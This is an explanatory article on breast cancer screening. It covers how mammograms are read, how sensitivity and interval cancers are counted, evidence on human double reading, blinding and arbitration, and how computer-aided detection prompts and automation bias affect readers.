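# Computer-aided detection and double reading in mammography screening

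## How screening mammograms are read and how errors are counted

Mammography screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms of breast cancer, to find cancers early, when treatment is more likely to prevent a death. England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). A trained reader looks at each examination and decides whether the woman needs further tests. Many programmes have two readers look at every examination, so that one may catch a cancer the other overlooks. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers have offered software in place of the second reader. The older kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots for a reader to look at. The newer kind is trained on many mammograms with known outcomes and gives the whole examination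 a suspicion score.

### One examination, from invitation to result

Northern Ireland's programme invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. In 2023/24 it invited 87,275 women, and 64,494 attended (HSC Northern Ireland, *Breast Screening Programme Annual Report 2023-2024*, 2026). The usual examination takes two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). The images are held in a batch to be read after the woman has gone home.

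In the British programme, a reader typically goes through a batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms without a break, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a large English trial. The reader may be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial's records for about 1.07 million women and found a median reading time of 36 seconds per examination and a mean of 69. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 in Norway, after excluding readings of more than ten minutes, which they attributed to interruptions. The means are higher than the medians because a few examinations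 take much longer than most.

Reading ends with a decision to recall the woman for further tests or send her a normal result. When two readers disagree, a third reader or a discussion decides, which is called arbitration. In the Norwegian programme, each reader scores each breast from 1 to 5, and an examination goes to a consensus meeting if either reader gives a score of 2 or more. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting, and the programme recalled 3.2% of women.

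A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic, where staff examine her, take more images and may take a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that England recalled 68,664 women in 2023/24 and that 16,677 of them, about one in four, had cancer. The others return to routine screening after some anxious weeks. Programmes therefore limit recall rates. In Northern Ireland, the acceptable rate is under 9% at a woman's first screen and under 4% at later ones, and the actual rates in 2023/24 were 5.1% and 2.1%.

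### Finding a feature and judging it

A reader can miss a visible cancer because she never looks directly at it, or because she looks at it and judges it harmless. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, make this distinction between failures of search and errors of interpretation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a similar sequence of search, recognition and decision.

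The difference between finding a feature and judging it matters because software may affect either step. CAD works on finding by putting a mark (a prompt) on the image. In their review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) stress that a radiologist must then accept or dismiss the prompt. A prompt may do little for a cancer that the reader has already seen and dismissed, unless she treats the prompt as a second opinion and reconsiders. A suspicion score for the whole examination bears more directly on judging. It can lead a reader to reconsider a feature she has already seen, but a score alone doesn't show a reader who has found nothing where to look.

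### Rare cancers and the reader's attention

English screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women. In North America the figure is closer to 3 or 4, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At the English rate, a reader who works in batches of 40 women sees a detectable cancer roughly once every three batches. Everything else is normal, or odd-looking but harmless.

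Readers may miss some cancers because cancers are rare in screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers (30%). Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were almost certainly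 visible on the mammograms.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. One was real work and the other a test, and in the clinic only one radiologist saw each case. The effect also does not always appear. An experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, though its task was fairly easy. Still, the clinical result fits the laboratory pattern, so a test set in which half the women have cancer may make readers look better than they are in routine screening.

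The evidence on reader fatigue is more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed readers through as many as 200 examinations without a break of 20 minutes or more and found no fall in cancer detection. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th examination, so overall accuracy improved. They attribute this to readers becoming more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on, which mostly spares women without cancer. An earlier Norwegian study did find a small drop in detected cancers, so the question is not fully settled.

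### The error measures, worked for 10,000 women

The table below follows 10,000 women through one round of screening at roughly English rates. For every 1,000 women, England's guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), gives about 9 cancers found at screening and about 3 found in the years afterwards. The 4% recall rate is rounded from the 4.14% and 4.17% that HealthManagement (2016) reported for the two arms of the CO-OPS trial.

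| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 30 | 9,570 | 9,600 |
| All women | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The measures come straight out of it:

- **Recall rate**, the share of screened women whom the programme recalls: 400 / 10,000 = 4%.
- **Detection rate**, the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened: 90 / 10 = 9.
- **Sensitivity**, the share of cancers that the programme recalls: 90 / 120 = 75%.
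- **Specificity**, the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall: 9,570 / 9,880 = 96.9%.
- **Interval cancers**, cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due: 30, or 3 per 1,000.

Even in a group of 10,000 women, sensitivity is calculated from only the 120 with cancer. If the 75% came from a real sample of that size, chance alone would give it a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 82%. Specificity is calculated from the 9,880 women without cancer, so its margin of error is only about a third of a percentage point either way. A study of this size can therefore measure the rate of false alarms precisely but the rate of missed cancers only roughly, which is why a serious comparison of reading arrangements needs tens of thousands of women.

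Measuring sensitivity also takes time. On the day of the reading, the 30 women with cancer can't be told apart from the rest of the 9,600 in the second row. Their cancers are found one by one, mostly through symptoms, and in England they are counted for 36 months. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* reports on a Spanish programme in which screening found 5,307 cancers and 1,653 interval cancers followed, only 484 of them within the first twelve months. Sensitivity would have been 92% if counting had stopped after a year, but it is 76% when all the interval cancers are included.

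For the same reason, the sensitivity of a programme that screens every two years cannot be compared directly with that of a programme that screens every three. Missing records of later cancers also raise the measured sensitivity. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report 8,761 cancers at screening and 2,046 in the next three years, which gives a sensitivity of 81%, but they warn that the cancer registry may not have reported every later case.

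### What an interval cancer proves

An interval cancer does not always mean that a reader made a mistake. According to the same English guidance, when the earlier mammograms are reviewed, about 80% of interval cancers show no visible sign, 13% show subtle changes that most readers would have passed as normal, and 7% show changes that most readers would have caught. Of the 30 interval cancers in the table, that is about 24, 4 and 2. Better reading of the same images could have found perhaps six of them earlier, or more if software can detect signs that human reviewers cannot see even in hindsight.

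Other programmes put the avoidable share much higher. A Welsh review of 692 interval cancers, summarised in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, classed 17.7% as missed, and the Spanish radiologists classed 23% (235 of 1,012) as missed. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap. England reserves its worst category for images on which every reviewer agrees that the woman should have been recalled, and Evans and colleagues point out that estimates of missed cancers vary depending on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. The rate of interval cancers is a more reliable measure than the share that reviewers attribute to reader error.

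Counting interval cancers misses some errors, though. If a reader misses a slow-growing cancer and the next routine screen finds it, it is counted as a success of the later screen rather than as an interval cancer. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues added to the clinic's caseload were of this type, visible on a mammogram that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before the diagnosis.

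Many studies report the detection rate instead, because it is available within weeks. A higher detection rate does not by itself prove benefit, because some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that without screening they would never have been found or threatened the woman's life. HSC Northern Ireland estimates that in the UK, three women are diagnosed with and treated for such a cancer for every breast cancer death that screening prevents.

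The English programme uses cancer detection as a proxy for deaths prevented, because data on deaths arrive too late to guide decisions. Its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) asks services to examine cancer detection alongside interval cancers. If a new way of reading finds more cancers and fewer interval cancers follow, at least some of the extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms, but if the number of interval cancers doesn't change, the extra detections are harder to interpret.

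### When a person and a machine both check

Double reading, in which two people read the same mammogram, is standard in most organised European programmes, according to Hovda and colleagues. *Breast screening*, England's guidance for image reading, makes it mandatory. In the United States, one reader is the norm. Adding a second reader doubles the reading work, and it raises cancer detection by 5 to 17% in the research that Azavedo and colleagues cite. Software could provide some of that gain with less labour, but only if it and the remaining reader do not make errors on the same women's mammograms.

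When a person reads mammograms with a machine, it matters whether the person still catches the cancers the machine misses. The usual figures do not always show this. Azavedo and colleagues review a British trial in which 28,204 women's mammograms each went through both double reading and reading by a single reader with CAD. Together, the two methods found 227 cancers, 170 of which both found. Each method's reported sensitivity, about 87%, is its share of those 227. This calculation leaves out any cancer that both methods missed, and Azavedo and colleagues judge the sensitivities too high because follow-up was incomplete.

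A shared miss, a cancer that both checks fail to detect, can happen in two ways. One is shared difficulty, where the same cancers are hard for both checks to detect even if neither uses the other's result. For example, a small tumour in dense breast tissue is hard to see because both appear white on the X-ray. A reader may miss it, and software running separately may give the examination a low score.

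The second route is influence, where the reader sees the software's output and decides differently because of it. Suppose the software marks a harmless speck in the left breast but misses a faint lump in the right. The reader checks the speck, dismisses it and gives the right breast only a quick glance. Without the software, she would have searched both breasts and recalled the woman. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output when it is wrong, including when it fails to mark something. Hovda and colleagues name it as a risk of showing readers what the software found. Influence can also help, as when a mark leads the reader to a cancer she had overlooked. The form of the output can matter too. The experiments in *The message matters* found that changing the software's yes-or-no recommendation changed how well people detected cancers.

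A reader and the software may miss the same cancer because the software's output influenced the reader or because the cancer is hard for both to detect. Hiding the output until the reader has decided removes only the first cause. Investigators can't separate the two causes by counting shared misses. They need readings of the same cancers with and without the output displayed.

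## Having two people read each mammogram

Two human readers can also miss the same cancers, and how often this happens depends partly on how the programme arranges the readings. It must choose the second reader, whether that reader sees the first reader's decision, and how to resolve disagreements. The simplest rule is to recall the woman if either reader wants to. The alternative is arbitration, by discussion or by a third reader. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) sorts the evidence by the version of double reading each study examined, and the results for one version often do not apply to another.

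### What a second reader adds

The 2008 paper on CADET II, a British trial of computer prompts, cites reviews in which a second reader raised cancer detection by 4 to 14%, or about 10% when pooled. Later, much larger studies of digital mammography found similar increases.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres, all of which used arbitration. Screening found 7,055 cancers. First readers flagged 6,428 of them, and only the second reader flagged the other 627, an increase of about 10%. The true gain over a single reader is probably a little under 10%, because arbitration also rules out recall for some women with cancer whom the first reader would have recalled. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of women, but after the second reading and arbitration the centres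 recalled 4.08%.

The screening programme in the southern Netherlands recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, and the second reader did not know the first one's decision. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 examinations there. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82, a gain of 13%. Second reading also raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Of the 612 extra women recalled, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first readers recalled.

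Posso and colleagues reached a less favourable result. Their *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 mammograms from a Barcelona programme that used consensus and arbitration. According to Coolen and colleagues, they found comparable detection rates with one reader (4.2 to 4.8 per 1,000) and two (4.6 to 5.2), and concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. The difference of about 0.4 per 1,000 is close to the 10% gain seen elsewhere, but in a study of this size it amounts to only about a dozen cancers. Coolen and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the smaller sample and partly to the programme's different design.

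The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. In the English records, 30.5% of the cancers found only by the second reader were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive cancers found only by the second reader were smaller (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm on average) and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. In the Dutch series, 59% of the invasive cancers found by second readers were of the lowest grade, against 40% of those found by first readers. Some of the extra cancers may therefore be overdiagnosed. Neither study can show whether finding them led to fewer interval cancers, because every woman had two readings.

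All of these studies also treat the first reader's decision as the one she would make if she were reading alone. Coolen and colleagues point out that a radiologist may read differently when nobody else will catch her mistakes. If she would recall more women when reading alone, the studies overstate what the second reader adds.

### Who the second reader is

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied eight Dutch radiologists' readings of 106,093 film mammograms. A single radiologist's sensitivity averaged 63.9% and ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Radiologists who recalled more women tended to find more cancers, while length of experience made no visible difference in this fairly experienced group. Second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers had missed, and two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of these. The benefit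 of double reading could therefore vary considerably depending on which radiologists do it.

In one study, trained radiographers performed as well as radiologists in key areas of double reading, according to a news release carried by DOTmed. In the Dutch study, two radiographers also read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not at first know their opinion. Duijm and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the radiographers had replaced the second radiologist and the programme had recalled every woman flagged by the radiologist or the radiographers. Sensitivity would have been 75.2%, compared with 68.6% for two radiologists who settled disagreements by consensus. The recall rate would also have been higher, at 1.96% instead of 1.36%. The gain in sensitivity does not show that radiographers detect more than radiologists, because some of it comes from the looser recall rule and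 some from having three readers instead of two.

English quality guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and readers who recall few women with readers who recall many. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) write in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* that busy units find this hard to arrange. In their analysis of 401,682 English examinations, agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Such readers appear to recall different extra women, most of whom do not have cancer. Pairing two of them would mainly add false alarms, or more work for whoever settles disagreements.

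### Whether the second reader sees the first decision

The most direct comparison of blinded and unblinded reading comes from the southern Netherlands, where the screening programme alternated between the two methods every month for two years from July 2009. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues report the results for 87,487 examinations in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014). The programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the unblinded ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). For every 1,000 women, blinding would mean 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls.

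Under that rule, the second reader cannot cancel a recall, so knowing that the first reader recalled a woman should not change the outcome. The extra cancers found in the blinded months most likely came from women the first reader had passed as normal, because a second reader who knows that her colleague saw nothing may be less willing to recall. The first readers may also have worked differently when they knew a colleague would see their decisions.

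*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded readings for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres in England, all of which used arbitration. When the first reader recalled a woman, a blinded second reader agreed in 61% of cases and an unblinded one in 67%. When the first reader did not recall her, seeing that decision made practically no difference. At a woman's first screen, the second reader's estimated chance of recalling her was then 2.33% if blinded and 2.32% if not.

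The English figure doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation of the Dutch result, because it counts all recalls, most of which are false alarms. In the English records described above, fewer than 1 in 1,000 examinations had a cancer that only the second reader found. Seeing the first decision could make a second reader miss some of those cancers without noticeably changing her recall rate.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | England, blinded | England, unblinded |
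|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for disagreements | Recall | Recall | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Blinding raised the recall rate in the Netherlands but was associated with a lower rate in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements between readers differently. Blinded readers disagree more often. In the Dutch programme, every disagreement led to a recall, whereas in England the mammogram was reviewed again, and many of the women then received a normal result. When an unblinded English reader follows her colleague's decision to recall, the woman is recalled without that review.

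The English evidence is weaker because the centres chose whether to blind the second reader. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although the second reader's decision came later and could not have influenced them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may have expected a colleague to see their opinion, or that the centres differed in other ways. The lower recall rate persisted in an analysis of the six centres that used both methods. Neither cancer detection nor sensitivity clearly changed.

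In Scotland, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can look it up, along with the name of the person who gave it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations read by 11 people in the north-east of Scotland. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. For four of the ten readers the team could test, agreement with the same partners also changed depending on who read first, which should not happen if the readings are independent.

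De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement among readers and cancer detection, and they suggest that newly qualified readers might learn from seeing a senior colleague's opinion. Their data are too weak to show that seeing it is harmless. They had no records of interval cancers, many pairs of readers had shared only a few hundred examinations, and nobody had recorded when a second reader looked at the first reader's opinion.

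### How the programme settles disagreements

If the 33 English centres had recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, the recall rate would have been 6.19% instead of 4.08%, so arbitration spared roughly 17,000 women a clinic visit in one year. In the wider CO-OPS trial, 13 centres settled disagreements with a third reader and 33 with a group discussion. Quinn and colleagues' figures also indicate the workload, as blinded readers disagreed about 14,262 of 401,682 examinations, or roughly 36 in every 1,000.

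Some women who are sent home after arbitration have cancer. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers more than a million examinations in Norway, including 40,312 that were judged normal at a consensus meeting. Doctors later diagnosed interval cancers in 117 of these women, which was 6.5% of all interval cancers in the programme. Not all of the 117 were mistakes. These women developed interval cancers at a rate of about 2.9 per 1,000, while the rate for all screened women works out at about 1.7, so many of the 117 would have been expected even in an ordinary group of women. However, the count leaves out cancers found at the next routine screen.

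A Dutch experiment suggests a larger loss. Researchers took the examinations from the blinding study and had a third radiologist decide each case on which the original readers had disagreed. As Cooper and colleagues recount, arbitration would have lowered the recall rate for blinded reading to 2.2%, but it would also have lowered sensitivity from 83% to 76%. For unblinded reading, sensitivity would have fallen from 76% to 73%. Arbitration would thus have cancelled the whole gain in sensitivity from blinding. The third radiologists were judging old examinations, though, and might have been more cautious if their decisions had determined whether women were recalled.

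Experience in working programmes is more favourable to consensus review. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study led by Nuala Healy in which consensus review lowered recall rates without affecting cancer detection. In Duijm and colleagues' study, recalling every woman the radiologists disagreed about, instead of using consensus, would have led to 25 more recalls and one more cancer found. Consensus had few chances to miss a cancer in that study because the two radiologists rarely disagreed. The second reader could see the first opinion, although she tried not to look before deciding.

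A programme can also arbitrate only disagreements about less suspicious features, and recall a woman whenever either reader considers a feature highly suspicious. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested this in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, using disagreements about features in the category that Dutch readers use for low suspicion. Arbitration lowered the recall rate without reducing detection or sensitivity.

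### How far two readers' misses overlap

A hypothetical example shows how much two readers' misses overlap if the second reader adds a gain of 10%. Suppose that 100 screened women have cancer and that each reader has a sensitivity of 80%. The first reader finds 80 cancers and misses 20. If the second reader's misses were independent of the first's, she would find 80% of those 20, or 16. Together they would miss 4 cancers, for a joint sensitivity of 96%.

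Suppose instead that the second reader raises detection by a tenth, as in the studies above. The pair then finds 88 cancers and misses 12. If nothing else intervenes, the second reader has found 8 of the 20 cancers that the first reader missed. She has therefore missed 60% of them, three times her usual rate of 20%.

With arbitration, some of the 12 may not be shared misses. For example, the second reader may have flagged 10 of the 20, and arbitration may then have dismissed 2 of them. In that case, only 10 of the 12 are shared misses, because a reader had found the other 2.

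Records from Copenhagen make it possible to separate the two kinds of loss. Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, analysed 54,808 examinations that two radiologists had coded independently, with a consensus discussion when they disagreed. They followed the women for up to two years and counted 578 cancers. The breakdown below uses their figures and assumes that consensus never dismissed a woman whom both readers had flagged.

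| Women with cancer | Second reader flagged | Second reader passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged | 301 | 78 | 379 |
| First reader passed | 55 | 144 | 199 |
| Total | 356 | 222 | 578 |

The second reader missed 38% of all the cancers but 72% of those that the first reader had missed (144 of 199). If the misses had been independent, about 76 cancers would have been missed by both readers, roughly half the actual number. At least one reader flagged 434 cancers, or 75%, whereas independent readers would have flagged 87%. Consensus then dismissed 18 of the 434, nine flagged by each reader, which lowered the Copenhagen programme's sensitivity to 72.0%. Cancers that neither reader flagged outnumbered those dismissed at consensus by eight to one.

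Many of those shared misses may be cancers that nobody could have seen. English reviewers find no sign of about 80% of interval cancers on the earlier mammograms. If the same were true of Copenhagen's 162 interval cancers, about 130 would have been invisible, and only about 14 of the 144 shared misses would have been visible. The second reader would then have missed about a fifth of the visible cancers whether or not the first reader had found them, so the two readers would have been close to independent on those cancers.

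That result depends heavily on the share of invisible cancers. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the second reader would have missed nearly half of the visible cancers that the first reader missed, and still only a fifth of those that the first reader found. Whatever the true share, another human reader will not find the invisible cancers. Software could find them only if it detected signs that people do not recognise.

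The English data that Quinn and colleagues analysed show the same overlap among readers who reported that they could not see each other's decisions, so one reader's influence on the other is unlikely to be the main cause. Neither reader recalled 2,925 of the 6,856 women with cancer, and the second reader passed 87% of those the first had passed. These figures exaggerate the problem because they include cancers found at the next routine screen, about three years later. Many of those cancers were probably too small to see at the earlier screen or had not yet developed.

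The same records include about 390 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall but whose cancer was found only later. Some were not recalled after arbitration, and the assessment clinic may have cleared others. Some may have developed a new cancer unrelated to what the reader noticed.

Programmes judge software against human double reading, in which the two readings are therefore far from independent. Software can match this standard without being independent of the first reader. In Copenhagen, a replacement for the second reader would have had to flag about 55 of the 199 cancers that the first reader passed as normal, without adding so many false alarms that the consensus discussion dismissed more cancers.

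## Adding computer prompts to a single reader: the intended procedure

The makers of CAD meant it to do only part of a second reader's work, the search for suspicious features. The remaining reader was still to judge each feature and decide whether to recall the woman.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 on 26 June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the device was meant to help radiologists reduce "observational oversights".

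### How the software chooses what to mark

Mammograms were still on film in 1998, so the first step was to digitise them. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, ImageChecker scanned each film with a laser, and a computer then searched the digital copy for suspicious areas.

The software searches for microcalcifications and masses, according to *ImageChecker® CAD Computer Aided Detection*, the product page of its present maker, Hologic. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that appear as bright dots. Single specks are common and usually harmless, so CAD programs look for several close together. A mass is a patch of dense tissue, and it is more suspicious if lines radiate from its edge.

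This search produces many candidates, most of them normal tissue. For each candidate, the software measures features chosen by its programmers, such as the number of specks in a cluster or the sharpness of a mass's edge. A classification program fitted to mammograms with known diagnoses combines these measurements into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the software places a prompt on the spot. In this basic form of CAD the reader does not see the scores, so she cannot tell whether a spot without a prompt fell just short of the threshold or was never a candidate.

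ImageChecker displayed its prompts on a video copy of the mammogram, and the radiologist went back to the original film to check each one. The software used only the current images. In its manual for a later version, R2 Technology notes that the device is not designed to detect changes from other mammograms, whereas a human reader can often compare the new images with those from the previous screening.

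With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer cancers but places more prompts on normal tissue. CAD makers set the threshold low because an unmarked cancer defeats the purpose of the product, while a reader can dismiss a false prompt. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, cite a reported sensitivity of up to 90% for ImageChecker and an average of 2.06 prompts per woman.

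At that rate, 10,000 women's mammograms would carry about 20,600 prompts. On the English figures used earlier, about 120 of the women would have cancer. If the software marked 90% of those cancers, each in both views of the breast, about 216 prompts would be correct and the remaining 99% would be false.

The 90% figure also depends on which cancers are in the test. In a British trial for the Health Technology Assessment programme, 50 readers read mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, with and without ImageChecker. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* that the software missed about 16 of the 60 cancers, a sensitivity of about 73%. Twenty of the 60 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had classed as missed at screening, so these cancers were probably harder to detect overall than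 those in an ordinary screening round.

### What the absence of prompts means

If the software's threshold is set so that it misses few cancers, it will also place prompts on most normal mammograms. In the British trial's three sets of cases, the share of normal examinations with no prompts ranged from 23% to 41%. The table below uses a share of 30% and the reported sensitivity of 90% to calculate results for 10,000 screened women. It is also based on the pessimistic assumption that all the cancers the software missed were on examinations with no prompts.

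| | Cancer | No cancer | All women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt | 108 | 6,916 | 7,024 | 1.5% |
| No prompts | 12 | 2,964 | 2,976 | 0.4% |
| All women | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

Before the reader looks at the software's output, the chance that a woman has cancer is 1.2%. A prompt anywhere on her mammogram raises it only to 1.5%, and the absence of any prompt lowers it to 0.4%. The true figure for mammograms without prompts would be even lower, because some of the cancers that the software misses are on mammograms with false prompts elsewhere.

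A reader can therefore reasonably take some reassurance from an unmarked mammogram. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, point out that telling readers to disregard the absence of prompts may be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it asks them to ignore useful evidence. They suggest teaching readers a rule of thumb for giving this absence roughly the right weight.

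The right weight is hard to find, though, because it differs between kinds of cancer. Suppose a reader is unsure about a faint distortion. She needs to know how often the software marks cancers that look like this one, which may be much less than 90% of the time. If it marks only half of them, the absence of a prompt can at most halve the odds of cancer. If she relied on the average figure of 90%, she could cut the odds to a tenth.

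Experience may not correct this mistake. A reader can recognise a software miss on the spot only if she has found the cancer herself. If she also overlooked it, she learns of the miss months or years later, if at all. Meanwhile, she sees thousands of unmarked mammograms from women who turn out to be healthy.

### Reading first, or reading with the prompts in view

A reader can use CAD in two ways. She can read the mammogram on her own and reach a provisional decision before looking at the prompts, or she can look at the mammogram and the prompts together from the start. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes these as second-reader use and concurrent use.

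The FDA's approval of ImageChecker describes prompts that the radiologist sees after finishing the initial reading. The FDA summary for a rival product, Second Look, republished by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, contains the same condition. The American rule for this type of software also excludes using it to replace a radiologist's review. CAD was thus an addition to ordinary practice in the United States, where one reader is the norm, whereas a European programme that used it in place of a second reader would have one fewer person reading each mammogram.

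R2 Technology also warned users that the software leaves some lesions unmarked, and that they should still follow up any finding of their own that it did not mark. If readers obey this instruction and read the mammograms before seeing the prompts, they still recall every woman they would have recalled without the software, plus a few others because of a prompt. Sensitivity therefore cannot fall, and neither can the number of false alarms, since readers may not use a missing prompt to dismiss a harmless feature.

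Alberdi and colleagues describe this as the assumption that computer support "could do no harm", and they doubt that readers can follow the instruction it depends on. Much of a reader's skill is recognising patterns without conscious rules. If she gradually comes to treat a missing prompt as evidence, she may not notice. Researchers who watched readers work with ImageChecker saw some use prompts, and missing prompts, to help decide on features they had already found.

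The software could also do harm even if the reader never withdraws a recall. Suppose she sees an ambiguous patch and, without CAD, would recall the woman to be safe. With CAD, she provisionally passes the mammogram, intending to recall the woman if the software marks the patch. If the patch is a cancer that the software misses, the woman receives a normal result. The reader has followed the procedure, but her threshold for recall rose before she saw any prompts.

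Making sure that readers examine the films before they see the prompts is also difficult. In the British trial, the investigators told readers to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the printout with the prompts, but the printout was available throughout. A workstation could require the reader to record every suspicious feature before it displayed any prompts, but Alberdi and colleagues expect readers with a heavy workload to find this cumbersome.

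Reading with the prompts in view saves time, and some later software is intended to be used this way. For instance, iCAD's *ProFound AI DBT 3.1. Software Labeling and User Manual US* (2024) covers a deep-learning product for breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray method that produces a stack of thin slices through the breast. Physicians are meant to use the software while they read the images.

### A model in which the reader and the software search separately

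Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out to predict how many cancers a reader with CAD would miss. They worked at a centre for software reliability in London and borrowed a method from engineering, where designers often install two components so that if one fails, the other may still work. They treated the reader and the software as two such components. Their formulas cover only women who have cancer, so a "failure" is always a missed cancer and false alarms are not counted.

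Their first model, which they call parallel detection, corresponds to reading first. The reader and the software each search the mammogram, and the reader then judges everything that either of them has picked out. The search fails only if both overlook the cancer. The probability of this is

P(both overlook it) = P(Mf) × P(Hmiss) + covariance

Here Mf means that the machine fails to mark the cancer, and Hmiss means that the human reader overlooks it. The covariance measures how much the same cancers tend to be difficult for both. If difficulty for the machine is unrelated to difficulty for the reader, the covariance is zero and the probability that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates.

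Some invented numbers show how much the covariance can matter. Suppose the reader and the software each overlook 10% of cancers. If the covariance were zero, both would overlook 1%. Now suppose that each overlooks 5% of the easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, and 55% of the difficult ones. Each still overlooks 10% on average, but the share that both overlook is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 3.25%

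The product of the averages is still 1%, so the other 2.25 percentage points are the covariance. Shared difficulty has more than tripled the number of cancers that both overlook, even though neither search influenced the other. If the software is good at finding the cancers that readers find hard, the covariance can also be negative. A program with a mediocre average could then be more useful than one with a better average that tends to miss the same cancers as the reader.

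The reader must still judge the cancers that she or the software has picked out. If she wrongly dismisses 10% of them, the overall miss rate in this example is 3.25% plus a tenth of the remaining 96.75%, or about 12.9%, compared with 19% without the software. Perfect software would reduce this only to 10%, because prompts that work as intended do not correct errors of judgement.

Two studies indicate how often the software marks cancers that readers miss. Warren Burhenne and colleagues, whose work supported the FDA's approval, estimated that prompts could have prevented 77% of readers' misses. The figure was much lower in the British trial, according to Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 paper. Readers without CAD made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer and got 741 of them wrong. The software had marked the cancer in 314 of those 741, or 42%. If readers had acted on all of those prompts and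 still found every cancer they had found without CAD, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. Both estimates hold only if readers act on every correct prompt. Readers in the British trial did not, and CAD had no significant effect on their average sensitivity.

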